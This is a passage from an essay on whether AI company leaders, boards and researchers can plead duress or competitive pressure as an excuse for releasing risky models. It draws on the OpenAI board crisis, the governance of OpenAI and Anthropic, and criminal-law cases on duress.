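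On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors gave the public almost no details and told Microsoft, the largest investor, about the decision only just before announcing it.

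Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the board refused and appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch, in Murati's place. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The employees also had money at stake, because the turmoil might have ended a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

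Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. Altman did not immediately get his board seat back, and he accepted an outside investigation.

A law firm completed that review in March 2024 and found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. He then rejoined the board. The new board had commissioned the review and published only a summary, so the findings aren't conclusive. Still, the episode is poor evidence about what happens when directors try to stop a model, because these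 directors were trying to replace a chief executive they did not trust.

### What witnesses said at the Musk trial

Several of those involved testified in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI came to trial. Musk, a co-founder, accused Altman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. After three weeks of testimony, the jurors took two hours to find that he had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that they did not rule on the merits. Their role was only advisory, but the judge accepted their verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The trial produced sworn accounts but settled nothing about the dismissal, and the witnesses had reasons to defend what they had done.

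Toner said Sutskever had first approached her with serious concerns about Altman. According to live coverage by Robertson and Lopatto (2026), the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than any one event. Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year.

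Murati's testimony supported part of the directors' case. She said Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman told the court that his dismissal was an "incredible betrayal" and that the directors had barely explained it, Quartz (2026) reported.

Toner was bitter about Murati, whose conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the dismissal. Afterwards, Toner said, Murati was "remarkably passive" and did not tell her team about those conversations. According to a Verge report copied by thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026), Toner testified that Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow without realising that "she was the wind". Murati had apparently told the directors that she did not want to serve as interim chief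 executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Murati and the directors each seem to have been waiting for the other to persuade the staff.

The employees' letter also reflected motives other than loyalty. A former employee who had worked on AI safety told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

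### Whether the directors yielded

Directors can reverse a decision because they give in to pressure, because they have lost the means to carry it out, or because they now think it was wrong. Only the first raises a question about firmness. Altman's return looks like the first, but either of the other reasons could also explain it.

Sutskever said that he had changed his mind. He had considered the dismissal for a year and reversed himself in three days, during which nothing new about Altman's honesty became public. He did learn that the dismissal might destroy the company. A director can sensibly change her mind for that reason, or she can be frightened into it. The two look much the same from outside, and perhaps they felt much the same to Sutskever.

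Toner seems to have been less afraid of losing the company. Sutskever recalled in a deposition for the Musk case that when executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this would be consistent with OpenAI's mission. She had a point, since the board's duty was to humanity rather than to the business. But by Tuesday she could no longer choose between Altman's OpenAI and no OpenAI. If the staff had gone to Microsoft, they would have carried on building similar models there, with no nonprofit board above them.

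Loss of support is the better explanation for the three outside directors. They had resisted the investors on Sunday and obtained an investigation before they settled. A person of reasonable firmness in their position would probably have settled too, and might not have needed an excuse for doing so.

Their mistakes came earlier, and no threat had caused them. They could have secured Murati's public backing before the vote, chosen a lasting successor and prepared an explanation for the staff. The episode shows how hard it is for a board to keep out a chief executive whom nearly all the staff want to follow. It is weaker evidence of how a board would fare if it explained why a particular model is dangerous, especially now that some of OpenAI's own researchers are asking for a slower pace.

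### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove every director. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

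The foundation's independence is doubtful because most of its directors also sit on the company's board. Dismissing the company's directors for recklessness would mostly mean dismissing themselves. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Delaware's Attorney General required that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. The chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

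Anthropic gives the equivalent power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who own no shares in the company. After the November share offering, the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to elect the other three. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for renewable one-year terms. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

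The trust's majority on the board has limits. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that a board committee can reject the trust's nominee for one of the trust's four seats, or its removal of a director from that seat without cause, and send the matter to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

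A vacancy can also matter. In early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats, which left the board evenly split between directors it had chosen and the other directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Shortly before the offering, the Wall Street Journal reported that the trust could also block important decisions but that its terms were still secret (published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, 2026).

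| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the company's directors | The foundation elects all of them | The trust elects four, shareholders three |
| What directors may weigh on safety | Only the mission | Profit, the people affected and the mission |
| Direct power over a release | The foundation's safety committee can halt it | The trust acts mainly through the directors it elects |
| Publicly known to have stopped a model | No | No |

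The last row may be unfair to OpenAI's committee. Kolter told reporters that it could request delays until the company had reduced certain risks, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential (Fortune, 2025). A committee can also do its job without a confrontation if executives fix problems because they expect it to object. Anthropic's November delay came from its chief executive, and ABC News mentions no role for the board or the trust. Frazier calls Anthropic's arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the character of the individuals involved. Outsiders can't tell how firm any of these bodies is until it publicly refuses something the executives want.

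### Whether a board can plead weakness

Suppose a rival is taking a company's customers, and the board responds by releasing a model it believes is unsafe. The directors might say that no board could have resisted the pressure. It is unclear whether a board can have this kind of excuse at all.

The case against letting a company claim the excuse is that we forgive people who give in to terrible threats because people fear death and pain and love their families. A company has no fears and no family, so the excuse can apply only to individual directors, and each must point to what she herself stood to lose. Most would risk losing a seat, some fees and perhaps some friends, and facing a lawsuit that insurers would largely pay for, which is much less serious than the harm Toscano feared would come to his wife.

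On this view, a company can be fully to blame for a decision even when each of its directors has a partial excuse, much as a committee can reach a decision that none of its members likes.

On the normative reading of the test, reasonable firmness depends on how much others may fairly demand, not on a person's nerves. We make demands of groups all the time, so the test can apply to a company. If kidnappers threatened to kill twelve of a drug company's employees unless it handed over a dangerous chemical, and the board voted to hand it over, few people would condemn the company. The Model Penal Code leaves room for this verdict, since its definition of a "person" can include a corporation and the threat may be to somebody else.

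In this example, though, the twelve employees account for all of our sympathy.

 

A board that is protecting only its company's survival loses most of the sympathy it might otherwise get. Hobbes thought that no law could oblige a man to give up his own life, but courts routinely dissolve companies. People lose jobs and savings in a bankruptcy, and a board should care about them, but judges have long expected people to bear such losses rather than commit a crime.

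Another version of the reply is that a group can fail even when none of its members is weak. Suppose five directors would each vote to hold back a model if they expected the others to do the same, but none wants to vote that way alone. They meet by telephone at short notice, and nobody knows what the others think, so all five vote for release.

Whether a board stands firm depends on its voting rules as much as on its directors. If each of five directors independently has an 80% chance of standing firm, a majority will stand firm about 94% of the time. If the board can withhold the model only by unanimous vote, the chance that it will do so falls to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real directors influence one another and face the same pressure on the same day.

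One reason to excuse a board's weakness less readily than a person's is that somebody wrote the board's rules and could have written better ones, whereas a timid person didn't choose his temperament. Directors who inherited a bad charter may deserve some sympathy, in which case the founders who drafted it share the blame. The individual view therefore seems closer to the truth. A group's plea of duress is convincing when resisting would sacrifice people, but competition rarely puts a company in that position.

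### Building firmness in advance

If only individuals can plead weakness, a charter should protect individuals. Directors have less to fear from saying no if they own no shares, their legal costs are covered and the executives can't remove them. Anthropic's trustees own no shares and choose their own successors. Their one-year terms are a weak point, because a trustee who annoys her colleagues could soon lose her seat.

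If groups can also face pressure that nobody could fairly expect them to resist, directors should try to avoid getting into such situations. They can agree on a successor to the chief executive before they need one, tell staff in advance what would make them halt a model, and make sure the company could afford to wait. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its offering and the private share sale alongside it, but Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September. Nearly all of its long-term commitments are for computing power and infrastructure. A board that approves such contracts makes a long pause harder later, and it can't treat the bills as wholly external pressure.

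A frightened or divided board will also let a model go out if release is the default, but will hold it back by failing to agree if release needs a recorded vote in favour. Directors need less courage under the second rule because they can stop a dangerous model by doing nothing. However, a stubborn minority could also delay a model that hospitals or security teams need, so a board might reasonably reserve the rule for the most dangerous models.

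## How much a person must be ready to lose, given the harm at stake

A clerk who hands over a colleague's house key because a thief threatens to break his arm has a fairly good excuse. If the key opens a store of nerve gas, the same threat is a much poorer excuse. We may therefore expect more firmness when yielding would do more harm, and less when the threatened loss is greater. A director who votes to release a model might have lost only her seat and some fees by voting no, but to judge her we also have to know what the model might do to other people.

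### Small threats and serious crimes

In *Toscano*, the court listed both the gravity of the threatened harm and the seriousness of the crime as factors, but gave jurors no formula for weighing one against the other. The Model Penal Code excludes threats to property from the duress defense, however minor the crime.

Australia's federal code has no such minimum. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *10.2 Duress*, any kind of threat can count. The guide quotes the law professor Stanley Yeo, who pointed out that there is no necessary connection between the threat and the crime demanded. A gangster may threaten murder to get a parking space, or threaten to break a shop window unless someone commits murder. Jurors therefore have to decide whether the crime was a reasonable response to the threat. A threat to burn down a shop might excuse the owner for signing a false invoice, but is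 unlikely to excuse stabbing someone.

For a defence of duress, English law generally requires a threat of death or serious injury. In 2006 the Law Commission recommended extending the defence to murder, but only for threats of death or life-threatening harm (Law Commission, *Homicide law*, 2025). Under that proposal, a threat to break a man's legs might excuse him for burglary but not for murder.

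Even if competition counted as a threat, lab leaders would gain little from any of these rules. The prospect of losing customers might excuse an executive for announcing a product before it was ready, but that loss is much too small to excuse endangering lives.

### One's own life against other people's

The hardest cases are those in which the defendant would otherwise have died. In *Abbott v The Queen* (1976), the Privy Council ruled by three to two against the commune member who had killed a woman on his leader's orders. The majority feared what else the defence would allow, and asked whether there was "no limit to the number of people you may kill" to save yourself and your family.

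Anyone who would excuse Abbott for one death has to say whether they would also excuse him for ten, or for the hundreds who die in the judges' example of a bomb on an aircraft. Nobody can say exactly how many deaths are too many, but if there is a limit, proportion matters even when the person who yields is protecting his own life. The judges in these cases also worried about the opposite mistake of punishing people for not being heroes.

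In *R v Howe* (1987), the House of Lords held that duress is no defence to murder. Howe and Bannister, aged 19 and 20, had taken part in killing two youths on the orders of an older man named Murray. According to the case summary *R v Howe & Bannister*, the group tortured the first victim before he died, and Howe and Bannister said Murray had threatened to treat them the same way. Lord Hailsham answered that a reasonable person could see that an innocent victim's life was worth no less than his own.

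Hailsham's comparison is a good answer to a man who says he chose the lesser evil, but a weaker one to a man who pleads an excuse. The man pleading an excuse can agree that his victim's life was worth as much as his own and still say that nobody could fairly expect him to die for it. The comparison is more convincing when there are more victims, and when it is applied to people who would lose much less than their lives, as lab leaders would.

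In the England and Wales High Court's *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), the balance of lives favoured the defendants about as strongly as it could. They were adrift in an open boat after their yacht sank, and they killed and ate Richard Parker, the ship's boy. Nobody had threatened them. The jury found that they would probably have died otherwise, and that the boy, who was much weaker, would probably have died before them.

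The judges still found them guilty of murder. Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, noted that a ship might have picked them up the next day, in which case the killing would have been for nothing. He also objected that their principle would let the person who profits from a necessity decide whether it exists. The men had chosen to kill the weakest person in the boat. Lab leaders are in a similar position when they estimate both how dangerous their own models are and how much they would lose by stopping.

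### Doing harm and failing to prevent it

How much a person must be ready to lose also depends on whether she would be doing the harm or only failing to prevent it. A review of the philosopher Fiona Woollard's book on the subject, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, gives two cases in which either a man or a child will die. The man may let the child drown if saving the child would kill him, but he may not push the child into a pond to drown, even if that is the only way to save his own life.

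The general claim, which philosophers call the doctrine of doing and allowing harm, is that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, other things being equal. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, connects it with the thought that morality should not require us to sacrifice constantly to save other people's lives. There is always another stranger to save, so a duty to prevent every death we could would take up a whole life, whereas a duty not to kill leaves most of us free to do almost anything else.

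Woollard admits that the doctrine is puzzling, since the victim dies either way. Jeff McMahan raises the same doubt in a passage reprinted in *doing and allowing*, about someone who must either kill one person to save two or let the two die. He finds it hard to believe that how she acts on that one occasion could matter more than the entire extra life that is lost.

His example is a problem for anyone who thinks the distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it outweighs every difference in numbers. Here it is enough to hold the weaker view that people must bear a greater loss to avoid doing a harm than to prevent the same harm. Someone who rejects even that view would have to ask more of ordinary people, who could prevent deaths by giving away their savings, but would have no reason to ask less of lab leaders.

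Samuel Scheffler argued in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that people may give their own interests extra weight, so they need not always produce the best outcome. With a weight of ten, for example, a person may refuse a sacrifice unless others would gain more than ten times what she would lose. Scheffler did not specify a weight. His view seems to describe fairly how decent people live, since they spend money on their children's music lessons that could have bought medicine for strangers.

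Shelly Kagan objected that the same licence would sometimes let people do harm for their own benefit. If a man may keep a large sum of money when giving it away would save a stranger, the multiplier also seems to let him kill a relative to inherit the same sum. Hardly anyone accepts that, so people who do harm must have a much smaller licence than people who fail to prevent it, or none at all.

Lab leaders might also say that their critics are demanding heroism. Philosophers call acts that are good to do but not required "supererogatory". Modern discussion of them began with J. O. Urmson's 1958 article "Saints and Heroes", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Urmson's examples were a doctor who volunteers to work in a city struck by plague and a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. The soldier may feel bound to do it, but his comrades could not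 have blamed him if he had not.

Some philosophers deny that any act goes beyond duty, as Elizabeth Pybus did in *Saints and Heroes*, her reply to Urmson's paper of the same title. Most people would side with Urmson about the grenade, and his view gives lab leaders a defence against some demands. A chief executive, for example, has no duty to spend her whole fortune on preventing a rival's model from doing harm.

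In Urmson's "Saints and Heroes", a soldier throws himself on a live grenade, which he did not arm, to save his comrades. If he had armed it himself to win a bet, they would expect far more of him, and nobody would call it heroic to refuse the bet. Critics who ask a lab leader to stop adding to a danger are asking her to do the equivalent of refusing the bet. She may lose a lot by stopping, but that does not put stopping beyond her duty.

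### What kind of act it is to build a risky model

A lab leader could answer that she isn't doing harm, since her model has killed nobody and probably never will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* treats this as confusing whether someone did a harm or only allowed it with whether she guaranteed it or only made it probable. A driver who takes a blind corner too fast and hits a cyclist has harmed him, even though a collision was unlikely. If the road is empty, she has still imposed a risk on anyone who might have been there.

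A chief executive who orders a dangerous training run is like the driver in that she starts something that might kill people, most of whom have not agreed to the risk. The harm would come through the model's own behaviour or through someone who misused it, but she would still be at least partly to blame, as a man would be if he let a savage dog loose in a park and it bit someone.

A researcher who writes part of the training code contributes to a risk that also depends on other people's actions. If her company would replace her within a week, her work makes little difference to the risk, but she still takes part in creating it. A director who merely fails to object is closer to allowing harm than to causing it, but she is no longer a bystander if her vote authorises the training run. An employee who tests the model for dangerous behaviour may be reducing the risk, in which case she has nothing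 to excuse.

### A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone

Suppose a person's work on a new model adds one chance in a million that AI will kill all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is the number who might die multiplied by the chance that they will:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000.

If the added chance is only one in ten billion, the expected number is 0.8.

Both figures are guesses, but one in a million is not an absurd one for a single employee. If one researcher's work accounts for a hundred-thousandth of a 10% risk, the low end of Hubinger's estimate, it adds one chance in a million. If a chief executive's decision accounts for a hundredth of that risk, it adds one chance in a thousand, or 8 million expected deaths.

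The table shows whether someone is excused if she continues because she would lose one of four things by refusing. It applies only if continuing is wrong, since otherwise she would need no excuse.

| What she would lose by refusing | One in a million (8,000 expected deaths) | One in ten billion (0.8 expected deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million in shares | No excuse | Perhaps a partial excuse |
| Her work visa | A small partial excuse | Probably a full excuse |
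| Control of her company | No excuse | A weak partial excuse |
| Her life | A large partial excuse, perhaps a full one | A full excuse |

American regulators generally value preventing a death at $10 million or somewhat more. At $10 million, her shares are worth a fifth as much as preventing one death, so they outweigh the risk only if it is smaller than one in 40 billion. Even if Scheffler's licence lets her count her own money as 100 times as important as other people's losses, the shares outweigh the risk only when it is below one in 400 million. To justify keeping them when the risk is one in a million, she would have to count her money as 40,000 times as important.

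The visa is harder to value in dollars. If losing it would be as bad for her as losing $10 million, the loss is equivalent to one expected death, which is slightly more than the 0.8 expected deaths at the lower risk and far less than the 8,000 at the higher risk. She still deserves some sympathy at the higher risk, because leaving the country may separate her from her family and end her career. A researcher whose own government would imprison her on her return is closer to the case in the last row of the table.

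A founder who loses control of her company normally keeps her shares. She loses her power and the project she has worked on for years, which is painful, but she remains safe and rich. If she also argues that her successor would be more reckless, she is offering a justification.

In an example for the last row, a gunman will shoot a researcher unless she starts the training run. If the run has a one in ten billion chance of killing everyone, even a stranger who cared about all people equally might tell her to start it, since one certain death is worse than 0.8 expected ones. At one in a million, starting it means 8,000 expected deaths to save one person, yet few people would condemn her as harshly as someone who shot 8,000 people to save himself. If she gives in, the chance that nobody dies is 999,999 in a million. Anyone who counts only expected deaths has to treat her choice and the shooter's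 alike.

The verdicts on money and control at the higher risk hold even if the numbers change a lot. If the risk is one in a billion rather than one in a million, there are still 8 expected deaths, worth $80 million at the regulators' valuation, against $2 million in shares. The verdicts in the right-hand column are much less stable, and only the one on a person's life is secure. At 0.8 expected deaths, someone who may count her own money as just over four times as important as other people's losses can keep the shares.

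### Why expected deaths do not settle blame

Ordinary driving also imposes expected deaths. At the recent American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years adds about 0.006 expected deaths, including her own. The lower risk in the example therefore equals about 130 lifetimes of driving. We don't blame careful drivers for their share, partly because most of the people they endanger also use the roads and live under the same traffic rules. The 8 billion people in the example have accepted no such arrangement with an AI company, and many of them may never use its products.

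Blame also depends on what a person knew. A researcher who adds risk after reading the evidence that a model is dangerous is much more to blame than one who adds the same risk after reasonably relying on a safety report that turned out to be wrong.

The figure of 8,000 also doesn't show whether people die separately or all at once. Eight thousand separate fatal accidents would be a disaster, but the world would recover. If everyone died at once, nobody would be left to recover, and there would be no later generations. People who care about those generations will think that 8,000 understates the harm. We have to weigh this harm against our sympathy for the researcher with a gun at her head, and no way of doing so is obviously correct.

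### Critics who would have kept the shares

Most people who criticise lab leaders have never had $2 million in shares to lose, and many would probably keep them. The Code's drafters would have seen their criticism as hypocritical, but Lord Coleridge took the opposite view in Dudley and Stephens. "We are often compelled to set up standards we cannot reach ourselves," he said, and a man may not call temptation an excuse just because he might have yielded to it himself.

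Coleridge's view makes sense for a standard that many other people can meet. A recovering gambler can truthfully say that it is wrong to bet the rent, and his own weakness may even have taught him why. The view makes less sense for a standard that nobody could meet, because then the problem is the standard, not the judge. Giving up $2 million is hard, but Kokotajlo was ready to lose nearly that much when he left OpenAI.

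A critic who would have kept the shares may still be poorly placed to scold the leader, and he should probably leave out the contempt. But he can say that continuing is wrong and ask the leader to stop, because he is one of the 8 billion people at risk. In the same way, a man can ask his neighbour to put out a bonfire beside his fence without first showing that he would never have lit one himself.

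### When nobody knows the risk

Uncertainty about the risk reduces how much a lab leader can be expected to sacrifice, but usually not by enough to excuse her. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that her model adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and that it adds a one-in-ten-billion chance. The expected number of deaths is the average of 8,000 and 0.8, which is about 4,000. That is half what it would be if she were certain of the higher risk, but still far too many for the loss of her shares to excuse her.

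Her own loss is also uncertain. If a delay has a one in four chance of wiping out $2 million in shares, the expected loss is $500,000. Lab leaders tend to discount the danger to others as speculative but treat the loss of their lead as certain. Lord Coleridge's remark about the ship that might have come the next day applies to them too, because a person who does harm to escape a loss that might never have come has a weaker excuse.

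The plea is stronger when the risk is so small that she can't tell whether stopping would raise or lower it. If the risk is one in ten billion, an effect too slight to detect, such as that of a rival hiring one of her engineers, could cancel the benefit of stopping. A rule that forbade every act with a tiny chance of catastrophe would forbid nearly everything, including most attempts to prevent catastrophes. She can't use this argument if she has publicly said that the danger is large.

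It also matters why an executive doesn't know her model's dangers. Katz writes in *Excuse* that in some American states, a defendant who unreasonably believed that someone was threatening him may plead duress to an intentional crime but not to a crime of recklessness, because his mistake was itself reckless. Similarly, an executive who never paid for a serious study of the dangers may have an excuse for yielding to pressure, but not for failing to look.

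### A thousand small contributions

If a thousand people contribute equally to a model that adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, each adds a one-in-a-billion chance. In a world of about 8 billion people, that is about 8 expected deaths. Each person's part matters because so many people could die, even though she may feel that it is too small.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues against the idea that nobody is responsible for a harm made up of small contributions. He imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too slight for any victim to notice, but who together cause agony. If each torturer is innocent because his own button made no noticeable difference, then nobody has done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that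 together do harm.

Blame is also not split evenly among the people who take part in a wrong, so each of ten bank robbers bears more than a tenth of the blame a lone robber would. A person's role can still make a difference, and for some years British judges thought it did in duress cases. They allowed the defence to Lynch, who had driven gunmen to a killing, but not to Abbott, who had killed with his own hands. They later abandoned the distinction as unprincipled. It may have been too crude for murder trials, but it is reasonable to expect less of an engineer who maintains a company's computers than of the executive who decides what to train on them.

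Small steps can mislead a single person in a similar way. Katz recounts how Chinese captors in the Korean War began by asking American prisoners to agree that the United States was not perfect. They then asked for a list of its faults, and later for an essay, which they might broadcast. Many prisoners found they had become collaborators without facing a strong threat. Courts have generally refused to treat such persuasion as duress.

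An AI company can build up a large risk in small steps. Twenty models that each add a risk of one in 20 million together add about one in a million. An executive who compares each small increase with the revenue she would lose that year may decide each time to continue, and never ask whether she would have accepted the total risk at the start. It would be fairer to compare the total risk with everything she would have lost by stopping at the first model.

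### Excused in part

In many of these cases, the person has a partial excuse. They did wrong and are to blame, but less than someone who did the same thing under less pressure.

English law already has verdicts of this kind for some killings. A defendant who killed after losing control in certain circumstances, or while suffering from a serious mental abnormality, is guilty of manslaughter instead of murder. In June 2026, the Law Commission proposed a new verdict for these defendants, "murder with a partial defence". The verdict would still be called murder, but its name would show that the defendant was less to blame. Judges could choose any sentence up to life imprisonment, according to the Law Commission's consultation questions.

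The proposal does not yet extend to duress, which the Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* (2026) leaves to a separate paper. The Commission had earlier provisionally suggested making duress a partial defence to the most serious kind of murder, but its final report in 2006 recommended a full defence. The Commission argued that a person who kills under duress has a better excuse than one who kills after provocation, because he acts to avoid death or serious injury. It also thought that a partial defence would be inconsistent with how duress works for other crimes.

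The Law Commission reports that two critics preferred the earlier suggestion. Jonathan Rogers thought that a person who intends to kill decides that one innocent life is worth more than another, a decision "that is not theirs to make". In his view, a conviction for a lesser degree of murder would let the court condemn that decision while still being lenient. William Wilson wanted a special name for the offence, so that the coerced killer would not be labelled a murderer but would still be recorded as responsible for an innocent person's death.

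The disagreement is partly about who should get a partial excuse. If a person of reasonable firmness would have yielded, it seems unfair to leave the defendant with half the blame. But firmness comes in degrees, and some people fall just short of the standard. Suppose that, for a given harm, we may expect a researcher to give up her job but not her freedom. A researcher who yields to save her family's home comes closer to the standard than one who yields to save a bonus, but they are treated alike if the only verdicts are guilty and innocent.

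Dudley and Stephens received something like a partial excuse after their trial. Lord Coleridge had said that if the law was too severe, it was up to the Crown to show mercy, and the Crown reduced their death sentences to six months in prison. They remained guilty of murder, but hardly anyone thought they deserved the usual punishment.

Outside court, where there is no sentence to reduce, a partial excuse mainly affects how harshly others should judge a person and what she still ought to do. A researcher who keeps training a dangerous model because she would lose her visa if she stopped deserves less criticism than a colleague who does the same work but is a citizen with savings. The researcher should still tell her managers what she thinks and look for a safer job with an employer who will sponsor her. If two years pass and she has not looked, the visa explains much less of her conduct than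 it did at first.

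## Whether the job calls for more firmness

The Model Penal Code has one standard of reasonable firmness, with no separate version for soldiers or police officers. Outside the Code, more is expected of people in some jobs than in others. A neighbour may stay out of a smoke-filled house because she dislikes smoke, but a firefighter needs a better reason. If running an AI company is one of those jobs, a loss that would excuse an ordinary person for continuing might not excuse a lab leader.

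### Dražen Erdemović

In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb Army attacked the enclave of Srebrenica, separated the Muslim men from the women and children, and executed the men at various sites, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*. Erdemović belonged to a sabotage unit he had joined voluntarily. On 16 July, at a farm near Pilica, he took part in a massacre of about 1,200 men and boys and killed about 70 of them himself. He said his own side would have shot him if he had refused.

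He pleaded guilty before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, and received ten years in prison. In October 1997 the appeal judges ruled by three to two that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who has killed innocent people (ICTY, *Erdemovic case*, 1997). They also let him plead again because nobody had properly explained the charges to him, and he eventually received five years.

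In a joint opinion published by the ICTY (1997), Judges McDonald and Vohrah, two of the majority, relied mainly on a rule that duress never excuses a soldier for killing the innocent, which they thought necessary to deter atrocities in war. They also argued that soldiers must show "a greater degree of resistance to a threat than civilians", at least when the threat is to their own lives, because anyone who becomes a soldier must have thought about dying violently. They therefore compared Erdemović with an ordinary soldier instead of an ordinary person.

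This argument has a gap. A soldier accepts the risk that the enemy will kill him in battle. He does not obviously accept that his own commanders may shoot him for refusing to commit a massacre. The argument also doesn't cover threats to other people, since a man who has agreed to risk his life has not agreed to risk his daughter's. (Under the judges' flat rule, he would be guilty anyway.)

The argument fits lab leaders better than it fits Erdemović. The danger they cite is that a rival will overtake them, and anyone who runs a technology company must have thought about that.

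### Cassese's dissent

Antonio Cassese, the presiding judge, dissented in an opinion also published by the ICTY (1997). He thought the law should not set "intractable standards of behaviour" that require martyrdom, and that judges should apply the usual conditions for duress, including the condition that the crime not be out of proportion to the threat. In his view, a man who kills to save himself will rarely if ever meet that condition, because no judge can say that one innocent life is worth less than another.

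Cassese made an exception for victims who would have died anyway. He imagines a van driver who unknowingly brings prisoners to an execution site. To implicate him and keep him quiet, the executioners tell him to shoot one of the prisoners or be shot himself. If he refuses, the prisoners still die and so does he, so by shooting he isn't choosing his own life over a prisoner's.

McDonald and Vohrah called this exception a half-way house. It would excuse a man whose victims were doomed, but convict a father who shot an innocent person because a gunman was holding his child. They are right that the father deserves at least as much sympathy, but this seems a better reason to extend the exception than to abolish it.

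Cassese's two most vivid examples also fail to address part of the opposing argument. Besides the driver, he describes a starved concentration camp inmate whose guards will gouge out his eyes unless he kills another dying inmate. Neither man is a soldier, so someone could excuse both and still demand more firmness from Erdemović.

Lab leaders who say that somebody else would build the same model are making an argument similar to Cassese's, but the facts support theirs much less. Cassese required a high probability that the victims would die whatever the defendant did, and he would let a judge reject the plea as too speculative, or because the defendant had not done all he could to save them. Nobody can be that confident that a rival will cause a catastrophe, and an executive who refuses to build the model is not risking their life.

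The two sides also disagreed about mercy. McDonald and Vohrah denied that they were demanding heroism, because a court could reduce the sentence of a man who gave in, in some cases to nothing. Cassese answered that a court that imposes even a token sentence tells the man he is a criminal and should have acted differently. He was right about courts, but in ordinary life people often tell a friend that she should have held out and forgive her in the same conversation.

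Cassese did not object to higher standards for some roles. He noted that a special duty towards the victim can rule out the defence in several countries, and that a person of low rank is less likely to have had a real choice. After the Second World War, German courts sometimes excused men who served in execution squads, but not the senior officials who passed on the orders. Rank is only a rough guide, though, since Italian courts excused several officers who had organised or commanded executions under threat of being shot by their superiors.

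### Section 35 and the firefighter

Under section 35 of the German Criminal Code, a person who breaks the law to escape a danger loses his excuse if he could be expected to accept it. One example is a person who caused the danger himself, which would count against founders who helped start the AI race. The other is a person who has a "special legal relationship" that requires him to accept the danger.

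Under this section, a judge may not reduce the sentence of a person in such a relationship, but may reduce the sentences of others who lose the excuse. McDonald and Vohrah cited the section as a sign that soldiers might not have a complete defence, but the English translation they quoted appears to allow the reduction for people in such a relationship.

The section doesn't list the jobs it covers. In his lecture notes for law students, *Der verantwortungsausschließende Notstand und verwandte Fälle (Teil 1)*, Hefendehl (2023) explains that the duty must come with an occupation and be owed to the general public. The obvious examples are soldiers, police officers and firefighters, but judges also count. He traces the rule to the division of labour. Society can assign some people to face certain dangers only if they do not give way to the fear that would excuse everyone else.

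One of his examples is a firefighter who refuses to go out on a call because smoke might damage her health. She must accept the typical risks of the job because she chose it, knew it would involve such situations, and has other people relying on her. Similarly, a doctor must accept some danger of infection. A mountain guide must accept the usual dangers of mountains, but not the extra danger created by clients who lied about their climbing experience. Nobody has to accept certain or almost certain death.

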